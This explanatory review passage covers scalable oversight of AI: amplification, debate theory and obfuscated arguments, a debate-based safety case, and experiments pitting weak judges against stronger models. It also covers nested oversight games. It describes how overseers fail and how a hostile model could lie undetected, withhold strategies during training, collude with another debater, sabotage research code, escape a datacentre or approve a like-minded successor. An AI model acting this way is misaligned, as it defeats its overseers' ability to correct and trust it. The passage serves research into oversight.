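The researchers also trained models directly on correct answers for comparison. Amplification solved the same problems with at worst a modest increase in training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that splits questions. This suggests that a person could teach a model how to split questions with far less effort than supplying the answers.

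The trained model was always less accurate than its amplified overseer, as Christiano hoped, but errors passed from level to level. On each harder kind of question, the overseer was slightly less accurate than the model was on the next easier kind, because it needed several correct answers from the model. If the model gets 99% of questions about two or three applications right, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, only about 85% (0.99¹⁶) of questions about 32 applications will come out right, because each depends on 16 such answers. Some errors were visible because the splitting program returned a question mark when the copies' answers were inconsistent or inconclusive.

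These conditions favoured the overseer. The models had no outside knowledge that could put them ahead of it, and accuracy on a puzzle is weak evidence of whether a model could hide something from an inspector. The splitting program was also correct by design. Christiano and colleagues say that their results do not show whether people can split interesting real-world problems. A person may split a problem badly without noticing, or accept a chain of answers that each look sound even though the chain contains an error nobody can locate. Researchers have studied the second problem mainly in debate.

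### Christiano's view in November 2026

Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Patel (2026) interviewed him in a private capacity, and *Paul Christiano* summarises his views. He thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. This estimate covers current approaches in general rather than amplification specifically, but it is much less optimistic than the hope that the overseer would always be smarter.

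Christiano also thinks there is little time to improve the odds. He estimates about a one in three chance that superintelligence will exist within a year if developers don't slow down, and puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that Christiano might have described much the same dangers in 2016, apart from the timing.

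According to Patel, the remaining hope is that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence while they are rapidly improving one another. This resembles bootstrapping, with each generation helping to make the next one safe, but people would have to recognise a bad solution while understanding less and less of the work. Christiano wants developers to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research from theft, because a developer whose work could be stolen might be unable to slow down even after seeing its models go wrong. He doubts that developers' methods of assessing risk are mature enough to detect when models start to go wrong.

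## What must be true of the judge and the debaters for debate to work?

In amplification, a person has to split a hard question into parts, and may split it badly without noticing. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested having a second AI look for the weak part. Two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge prefers. The judge can know far less than either debater, as long as each debater can expose the other's lies.

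### The debate game

Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and then the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. If training works, both learn to answer honestly, and the developer can use their answers without holding a debate each time.

In one of the paper's examples, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong. The debate therefore ends only when a debater expects that nothing more it says would change the judge's mind.

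A debate follows a single line of argument. If Alice proposes Alaska and her opponent counters with Bali, she loses if she then proposes Hawaii, because she has admitted that Alaska was not the best answer. This keeps debates short even when a full list of the arguments would be enormous.

The proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while an honest opponent needs to find only one flaw in it. If the claim is true and the opponent is competent, the best way to win is to tell the truth. For this to work, judges must follow the unusual rule that a debater caught in one misleading point should lose, even if their other points still sound convincing. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether the claim is true in a particular setting.

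### Settling a large question by checking one step

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 0 to 15. The answer is 6, but Alice says 7. The judge asks her to split the range in half and say how many primes are in each half. Bob picks the half he thinks she miscounted, and she has to split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts |
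|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| 8–15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 14–15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Alice's counts have to add up to the false total she is defending, so at least one count is false in each round. After four rounds, she has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge divides it by 3 and Alice loses. If she had said 6 at the start and counted honestly, Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

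The judge only had to add small numbers and check whether one number was prime. Doubling the range adds one round, so a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers takes 100 rounds, although nobody could check that many numbers one by one.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to prove a general result of this kind. A computer solves a problem in polynomial time if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains yes-or-no problems where a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. A judge with one AI adviser can settle these problems, because the adviser supplies the proof and the judge checks it.

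With two debaters, Alice can win the argument for "yes" if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where q is the question, each x is a statement and H is the judge's verdict. In words, there is an opening statement for Alice such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge sides with her. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, formulas like this cover the whole of PSPACE. That class contains every problem a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. It includes counting primes and playing a perfect game of Go with a limit on the number of turns, and most computer scientists believe that it is much larger than NP.

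The theorem shows that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play produces the right answer, but not that a human can be that judge. It also assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob can't tell which of Alice's counts is false unless he can count the primes himself. The best algorithm the paper cites takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for a range of 2ⁿ numbers, which is about a million billion steps for 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

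### Four assumptions

The judge has to decide the final step correctly. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree about whether the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that it must be. But a judge might accept a step that only looks logical, or lose track of a long debate in which each step is easy to follow.

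People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion (belief bias). *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines such biases using AI-written debates that vary the style of argument but keep each speaker's facts, evidence and conclusion fixed. Irving and colleagues think that above some threshold of judging skill, only the debaters' ability would limit debate, but they don't know whether people are above it. They suggest taking majority votes, training judges and giving more weight to the best judges.

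If judges are not good enough at judging some kind of question, a debater may successfully argue that the question is too hard to settle, which does no harm. But a debater may also win by lying, and that failure goes unnoticed because the judge rewards the lie. Judges therefore have to accept well-supported arguments that a question is too hard to settle, but not so often that debate becomes useless.

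The debaters have to be about equally capable. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater could get away with lies that its opponent cannot expose. The usual remedy is self-play, in which the same model takes both roles. The first speaker may still have an advantage, but the developer can measure it and hold a second debate with the roles reversed.

The debaters also have to play well, since the theorem concerns optimal play and training only approximates it. Training might cycle, because once both debaters are honest, they could forget how to expose lies, and then one of them could win by lying again. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that current models can manage only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy drops sharply, whereas people can debate for hours. Experiments with these models may therefore be poor evidence about debates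 between much stronger ones.

Finally, the debaters must not collude. If the developer tried to reward both debaters for being honest, the debaters could agree on the same lie, because the developer has no independent way to tell whether they are honest. A zero-sum game instead gives each debater a reason to expose the other, but that reason disappears if one of them can hack the system that runs the debate and make both win every time.

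### When the liar is stronger

The prime-counting example shows why a better judge can't make up for a weak opponent. Suppose Alice can count primes and Bob can't. He knows that one of her counts for the two halves must be false but not which, so he has to guess. If he picks the half she counted correctly, she only has to defend true statements from then on, and the judge's check will support her.

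Bob catches Alice only if he guesses right in every round. His chance is 1 in 16 with four rounds and 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ with a hundred. If he guesses wrong, he directs the judge to a part of the argument that contains no lie, so even a perfect final check doesn't help. To the judge, the debate looks just like one that an honest Alice won. Training then rewards Alice for lying, and she gets caught less often as she gets better at it.

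Irving describes how a Go program trained only to beat an opponent of fixed strength soon learns moves that exploit that opponent, and then loses badly to stronger players. He noticed the same effect in his own game after playing too many weak opponents. A debater that trains against a fixed critic could learn arguments that work only on that critic, so the critic has to improve along with the debater.

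The argument for debate therefore allows the judge to be weaker than the agent but assumes that the debaters are equally capable. If the critic counts as part of the overseer, then the overseer is a weak human with a partner as strong as the agent.

### Obfuscated arguments

Self-play makes the debaters equally capable but doesn't make their tasks equally hard. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate. This is called the obfuscated argument problem.

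An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw, as an example with the unfactored number RSA-2048 shows. Computers can quickly test whether a number is prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 isn't prime. The liar argues that it has no prime factor below some number X and none between X and RSA-2048 itself, so it must be prime. The honest debater knows that at least one of those claims is false but can't say which. A debater who could reliably answer such questions could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor, which is far beyond known methods for a number this size.

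The honest debater can correctly argue that a valid test shows the number isn't prime. But the proof that the test is valid has several steps, and the liar can reply that one of them must be wrong, without saying which. Each debater now says that the other's argument contains an error that is hard to find.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and that checking the proof is easy. They worried more about what happened when people debated physics questions, such as problems about icebergs or a ball on a string. They had already found ways to prevent several simpler tricks. A debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was more convenient, so they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. Debaters could also gain by overstating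 their confidence. If a claim is 98% likely to be true and a liar says 99.99%, the liar's number will look better 98% of the time, so Barnes and Christiano switched to a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

They found no such fix for obfuscated arguments. To build such an argument, the liar picks a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The liar argues that the claim is true and that it supports their answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the liar has probably assumed enough false but plausible claims to support almost anything, without knowing which ones are false.

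Rejecting every long argument doesn't help, because honest arguments can look the same as obfuscated ones. Two honest arguments from the physics debates had reached about 30 claims each with less than half of their structure filled in. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident. If an argument needs 100 claims to be true, and each independently has a 99% chance, the whole argument has a 37% chance of being sound. Checking a few claims at random would probably miss the flaw in an obfuscated argument, because nearly all of its claims are true, and a judge with enough time to check them all wouldn't need a debate.

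An expert may also know the right answer without being able to give a short argument for it. People learn useful concepts from experience, and a layperson would need a very long explanation to see why those concepts can be trusted. Similarly, an AI might recognise that a conclusion is false but have no special insight into the argument a liar has built for it.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial computation, debate can establish only conclusions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also make random checks. The second debater then adds much less than the original PSPACE theorem suggested.

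### Two protocols for debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, reduce the computation an honest debater needs. Their protocols apply to questions that a step-by-step procedure of polynomial length would answer, even if the procedure consults human judgement. They prove that an honest debater can win with polynomial computation even when the liar uses an exponential amount. The judge has to supply only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the procedure is.

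For example, suppose the procedure takes a million steps. The honest debater carries it out and keeps a record. If the liar claims a different result, the two compare their records at the halfway point. If they disagree there, the first disagreement lies in the first half, and if they agree, it lies in the second. They keep halving the disputed stretch, and after 20 rounds only one step is left for the judge to check.

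A much more capable liar has no advantage here, because every false claim conflicts with a record the honest debater already has. So the debaters don't need to be equally capable if the honest one can feasibly carry out the whole procedure. An AI that knows an answer through learned intuition may have no procedure it can feasibly carry out, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

The 2023 protocols also cover random processes, which the 2018 halving method did not. Under the older method, a liar could claim that a coin had come up heads 100 times in a row, and the judge would find no single flip implausible.

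*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with obfuscated arguments more directly. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability and no longer has to name the false one. Alice can challenge his estimates.

Suppose Alice's argument needs 1,000 claims to be true and one of them is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice can't give better estimates, so she has almost nothing to gain by challenging his. Bob has successfully opposed the argument without finding the flaw, because his estimates imply about one error among the 1,000 claims, which is reason enough to doubt the conclusion.

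But Bob could give the same estimates if all 1,000 claims were true. If the claims are independent, a 99.9% chance that each is true leaves only a 37% chance that all of them are. An honest Alice can show that the estimate for a particular claim should be 100%, but this raises one estimate by a tenth of a percentage point and does little to support her conclusion.

The protocol therefore needs a stability condition: small changes in the probabilities of the claims must not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. An argument that fails if any one of its 1,000 claims is false does not meet this condition, but one based on 1,000 independent measurements could if its conclusion would survive a few dozen mistakes. Barnes and Christiano had earlier expressed a similar view, that people can trust a large argument if it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

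For stable arguments, the 2025 theorem shows that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. This is much less than it would need to find a hidden flaw, but it must still roughly match the liar's computation. In an online comment, Irving adds that the prover must know how to answer its own claims correctly. Otherwise, he says, a mathematical trick could rewrite any problem so that it seemed to have plenty of independent evidence, making the stability condition meaningless.

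Neither protocol has solved the problem of obfuscated arguments. Irving, who helped develop both, told 80,000 Hours in 2026, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He thinks obfuscated arguments could affect any method of scalable oversight, including amplification, once people can no longer judge the work reliably. A model might be good at finding evidence for a claim and bad at finding evidence against it, even when the evidence against it is stronger. It would then give wrong answers whichever method its developer used. Irving also says that later experiments have been too small or limited to detect the problem, so it is not very reassuring that they rarely report it.

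The stability condition may also exclude too many questions. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are either short or robust. Since the protocol gives no answer when stability fails, people would have to do without help on those questions or get it from a less careful system.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead studies protocols with only one AI, the prover. These protocols build on interactive proofs, which let a weak computer check work it has delegated to a stronger one. Because there is no second debater, no other participant has to match the prover's ability.

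### What a safety case needs besides debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, sketched one in 2025 for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, was one of the authors. They argue for four claims:

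1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. At that level of play, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small while the company uses the system.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

Debate theory mainly supports the second claim. The first needs what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee. A model might avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For instance, it could hold back a good counterargument it doesn't want people to know about. The debates would look normal, but the model would be far from its best play. One suggested test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not relying on Bob to hold something back. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees of this kind.

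The third claim depends on continued training. A model could behave honestly in training and change once people rely on it. The company would therefore keep evaluating every answer and action by debate and retrain the model at regular intervals.

The fourth claim is about the setting rather than the AI. With an error rate of 1%, a system that takes 10,000 actions could take 100 bad ones, and a hostile system could choose the most damaging moments for them. The safety case therefore applies only where a few mistakes do little harm. If ρ is the most that any single decision can cost and k is the delay before retraining, a system with a perfect training signal could come within roughly

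ρk√T

of the total value that an aligned system would achieve over T steps. The average loss per step falls as T grows, because √T grows more slowly than T. But the total can still be disastrous if ρ is large, for instance if one action could release a dangerous system.

To keep the stakes low, Buhl and colleagues propose using two copies of the model. One advises researchers but can't run code, and the other runs experiments in a datacentre with no outside connection. After perhaps 12 hours, the second copy sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. The questions exclude value judgements, partly because people are more likely to be biased about them.

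Buhl and colleagues also assume that the system is only slightly superhuman. Debate is meant for a judge who is weaker than the agent, but this safety case limits how much weaker the judge can be. A much more capable system might persuade the researchers to do something harmful, or find a way out of the datacentre, and the stakes would no longer be low. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case from their sketch, but they were hopeful that better techniques would fill the gaps.

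### Where Yudkowsky and Irving disagree

In August 2026, Yudkowsky and Irving debated scalable oversight and related questions for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that aligning superintelligence is probably "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving, now chief scientist of Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, indicated that he strongly disagreed.

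They agree that the danger is serious. Irving told 80,000 Hours that superintelligence will most likely arrive in two to three years and that developers should already have slowed down. But they disagree about whether institutions like today's can find a method that works and then use it.

Much of what Irving says about current research supports Yudkowsky's pessimism. Researchers can't prove that any current oversight method would work on a superintelligent model, even in a simplified mathematical setting. Their evidence comes from models that people can still supervise to some extent, and Irving expects models' behaviour to change in ways that are hard to predict once people can no longer supervise them. He also thinks safe training methods may be slower and more expensive than unsafe ones, perhaps by a factor of two to ten. Christiano, in his own exchange with Yudkowsky, considered a tenfold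 slowdown almost certainly fatal.

Irving is hopeful because researchers can discover how oversight of superintelligence might fail before superintelligence exists. Barnes found obfuscated arguments by watching people debate physics, years before AI systems could hold such debates. Resolution plans to look for other obstacles with small experiments and mathematical models, then show that one training method overcomes an obstacle and another doesn't. Irving expects AI to speed up the theoretical work in particular, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Even an incomplete theory would be valuable if a model that is already close to honest helps keep its own training on course. But six years after Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, Irving still knows of no good solution.

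The answer also depends on how much institutions would have to change. Irving thinks that a little pressure from governments could give developers enough time to use slower, safer methods. He estimates that slowing development down would require agreement from fewer than ten people, including the heads of AI companies and a few national leaders. But he adds that the company heads want to slow down only if the others do too.

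## How often does a weaker judge catch a stronger system?

The debate theorems describe perfect players, so they can't show how well real judges do against real models. Researchers have tested this by having weaker judges evaluate stronger AI systems on questions with known answers and counting how often the judges are right. Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. The consultant usually has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which imitates the worst case of RLHF, where the evaluator can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

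Debate can easily beat consultancy when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believes the consultant 90% of the time is then right in 90% of cases when the consultant argues for the correct answer and in 10% when it doesn't. That averages 50%, the same as guessing. A judge who answers alone is harder for debate to beat.

### Judges who can't see the text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo could read the whole story and argued for different answers over three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. The judge saw only the debate, but a tool marked which quotations came from the story.

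| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In earlier work, people who could read the stories answered 89% of similar questions correctly, so debate brought human judges close to the level of readers. The judges also had a good sense of when they were right. On the 65% of questions they answered with at least 75% confidence, they were right 94% of the time.

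The researchers also made the AIs more persuasive, for example by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing one. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This suggests that a more capable agent can be easier to judge if it has an equally capable opponent.

In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael says the AI judge in this study was too easy to exploit, since it believed consultants around 90% of the time. Michael and others then trained a better-calibrated judge and a model to debate, and judges still became more accurate as the debaters improved. In an earlier experiment, Michael's team hired half of New York University's debating team to argue about the same kind of stories, and debate beat consultancy there too.

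### Judges who lack the ability

Kenton and colleagues tested nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, everyone had the same information, so a debater's only advantage was ability. The last task combined text with images.

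Judges did better with debate than with consultancy throughout. When the article was hidden, debate also beat answering alone for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. But on the five tasks without hidden information, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
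| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no capability gap.

Gains are larger when the text is hidden from the judge, because the judge lacks facts that a verified quotation can supply. Kenton and colleagues point out that in the science-fiction study, quotations alone helped judges more than quotations with arguments, so most of the benefit may have come from finding evidence rather than debating it. A judge who has the facts but lacks ability may need that same ability to work out which debater is right.

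The judges' mistakes support this explanation. The researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge had decided wrongly, and in 11 of them the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to take this into account. The mistakes in 12 debates about common misconceptions had more varied causes. In half of these debates, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the interpretation that suited its answer.

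Training may also have put debate at a disadvantage, because developers train models to answer questions far more often than to judge debates. Kenton and colleagues suggest that some training in judging could help.

The study also let the AI argue for the answer it believed, as it would in real use. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 84% of the questions that involved no hidden information. In consultancy, judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. They caught its mistakes much more often when a second AI argued against it, though they also rejected more of its correct answers. This may be a good trade-off for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the agent to repeat it.

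### Objections that a judge can check

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a second AI helps a judge that can already see everything. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solved a programming or logic problem. Another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

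The study scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. It also measured how often judges who reached the right verdict had tested the claims themselves.

| Stronger model / judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judges who checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
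| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The last two differences are too small to distinguish from zero. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge often summarised the critic's objection instead of checking it. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at this, and the judge did its own checking. The gain came mostly from rejecting wrong solutions, which judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

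*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account by the same researchers, describes a success and a failure. In the success, the task was to build a tree (a branching network) of n points in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given number s. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples supplied with the problem and approved the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave the counterexample n = 3 and s = 3, where the program tries to build a tree that can't exist because the total must be at least 5. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program.

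In the other case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for 0 and approved it. The program had no such rule, which the judge could have seen by looking at the code.

A critic is useful only if it can see something the judge can't, so debate requires some capability gap between them. But the weaker judge must still be able to check an objection once the critic has pointed it out, and must bother to do so. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, which suggests that one good objection provided most of the benefit.

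Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and the more successful pairs were also the most capable. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. They recommend testing the models on a small sample of problems with known answers before relying on debate, to see whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks what it is told. Such a sample is hard to get for the tasks that most need oversight.

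### Human judges and flawed research

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, in which 507 people judged claims about ten scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well. About half began with a false belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers to a more specific question.

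Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. When the researchers combined several people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Even after a debate, a single person still chose the wrong answer in more than two out of five cases, compared with half for guessing.

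The AI judges had mixed results. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (a difference that could be chance), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The title therefore slightly overstates the contrast between people and models. The better models already knew most of the answers, so they had less room to improve than people did.

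Some weak judges may do better when the AIs cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step instead of competing. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, perhaps because an agreed conclusion is easier to follow than an argument. Stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. But cooperation removes debate's main protection against collusion.

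Most of these studies used models that had not been trained to debate, so they don't show what happens when an agent learns from a weak judge's decisions. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with RLAIF, a version of RLHF that uses AI ratings. They also cite an experiment in which training against a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning but taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

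Detecting sabotaged AI safety research is a harder test. A hostile model subtly changes a study's code so that the study reaches the wrong conclusion, and human reviewers do poorly at catching this. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, November 2026) reported that debate gave little or no benefit over a single AI judge. Sending many agents to look for different kinds of sabotage in parallel worked better, raising AUROC, the chance that a sabotaged project looks more suspicious than an honest one, by about 0.09, but that difference could be due to chance.

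The work is still in progress, so it is weak evidence against debate in general. But it is closer to debate's intended use than multiple-choice questions are, because the judge has to find a flaw somewhere in a whole research project rather than choose between two answers.

### Measuring success against the capability gap

These experiments compare particular models, so they don't show how quickly oversight gets worse as the capability gap grows. Engels and colleagues tried to measure this with games between Guards, the overseers, and Houdinis, the models trying to evade them.

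As a measure of general ability, g, they used each model's Elo score on Chatbot Arena. Between the two thresholds, g₁ and g₂, where extra ability starts and stops helping, a model's rating as Guard or Houdini is

E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁),

where E₁ is the rating at the lower threshold and α is the slope. If α is 2, a model that gains 100 points of general Elo gains 200 points in that role.

Engels and colleagues first tested their method on a counting game in which players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Weak models played badly, ratings rose steadily among better models, and they levelled off once models found the perfect strategy. The researchers then fitted lines to the results of four games that resemble oversight.

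| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of more general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | Guard improves, Houdini doesn't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | Both improve, Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | Both improve, Houdini faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulated company | Guard improves, Houdini hardly does | 9.4% |

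A general Elo gap of 400 means Chatbot Arena users would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. The estimates assume the Guard can use a chain of intermediate overseers if that helps, so they are the best results the fitted lines predict.

Debate's 51.7% success rate is hardly better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time. The rate is far higher than in the other three games, but a random Guard would almost never win those. Success generally falls further as the gap widens.

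The slopes may be more useful for deciding which kinds of oversight to develop. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the defender, mostly because better attackers wrote more backdoors that worked. Guards were no more likely to miss a working backdoor from a stronger model. In Debate and Wargames, extra ability helped the overseer more. But the models were acting out instructions to deceive, and a model that describes an escape in a game might not be able to carry one out.

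### Chains of overseers

Several proposals avoid a large gap between overseer and system by dividing it into small ones. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one slightly stronger still, and so on. Bootstrapping in amplification and the series of assistants in recursive reward modelling both use this idea, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. If a gap of 400 points is divided into four equal steps, each overseer is 100 points weaker than the model it oversees.

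The objection is that every step has to work. If each succeeds 90% of the time and failures are independent, five steps succeed with probability

0.9⁵ = 0.59,

and ten steps with probability 0.35. To have a 90% chance of completing five steps, the developer would need each one to succeed about 98% of the time.

Smaller steps are easier, but taking more of them adds chances to fail, so they help only if each step's chance of success rises enough to compensate. The table shows the chance of success for different numbers of steps, assuming that general ability raises both players' ratings equally and that the final model is 400 points ahead of the first overseer. The Guard's advantage is how far its rating exceeds the Houdini's when both have the same general ability.

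| Guard's advantage | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 | 91% | 94% | 93% |

In the first row, dividing the gap into more steps lowers the chance of success. Each overseer is weaker than the model it oversees and has no advantage to compensate, so every added step is another that will probably fail. In the second row, two steps are better than one, but four lose most of that gain. Chains can help more when the gap is larger. With a gap and an advantage of 800 points each, one step succeeds 50% of the time and five steps succeed 88% of the time.

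Engels and colleagues found the same pattern. When both slopes equal 1, a single step appears to be best whenever the Houdini has the advantage at equal general ability. When the Guard's advantage is very large, the best number of steps is about one for every 174 points of general Elo. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where extra ability helps the Guard more, the best number of steps increased with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for mid-sized gaps and one for larger gaps, because Guards start with an advantage but lose it as both sides become more capable.

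So chains help when overseeing is easier than escaping for two equally capable models, but they can't create that advantage. Even where they help, the final chance of success may be low, as the estimates for Mafia and Wargames show.

These calculations assume that the steps are independent, but Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and warn that errors could accumulate or cancel out over a real series of steps. If five steps each succeed 90% of the time, the chain could succeed anywhere from 50% of the time, if failures never coincide, to 90%, if they always do. A chain can also recover if someone notices a failure and goes back to the last trusted model. Recovery is less likely if a hostile model gets through, because it becomes the next overseer and can approve a successor that shares its aims.

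Developers would also have to repeat the process as they build new systems. If they have a 10% chance of permanently losing control on each attempt, their chance of keeping it falls below half after seven attempts.

### When overseers share blind spots

A developer might try to make each step more reliable by using several overseers. If five models each miss 10% of flaws and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss a given flaw only once in 100,000 cases. If they all have the same blind spots, together they will still miss 10% of flaws, as one model would.

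Carro and colleagues found some evidence that adding similar models to a panel of judges does little for its accuracy. They put AI judges in panels and instructed some to begin with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one. Increasing a panel of Claude Sonnet 4 copies from three to seven did not significantly change its accuracy. When seven copies watched a debate and then discussed it, their accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. Panels drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%.

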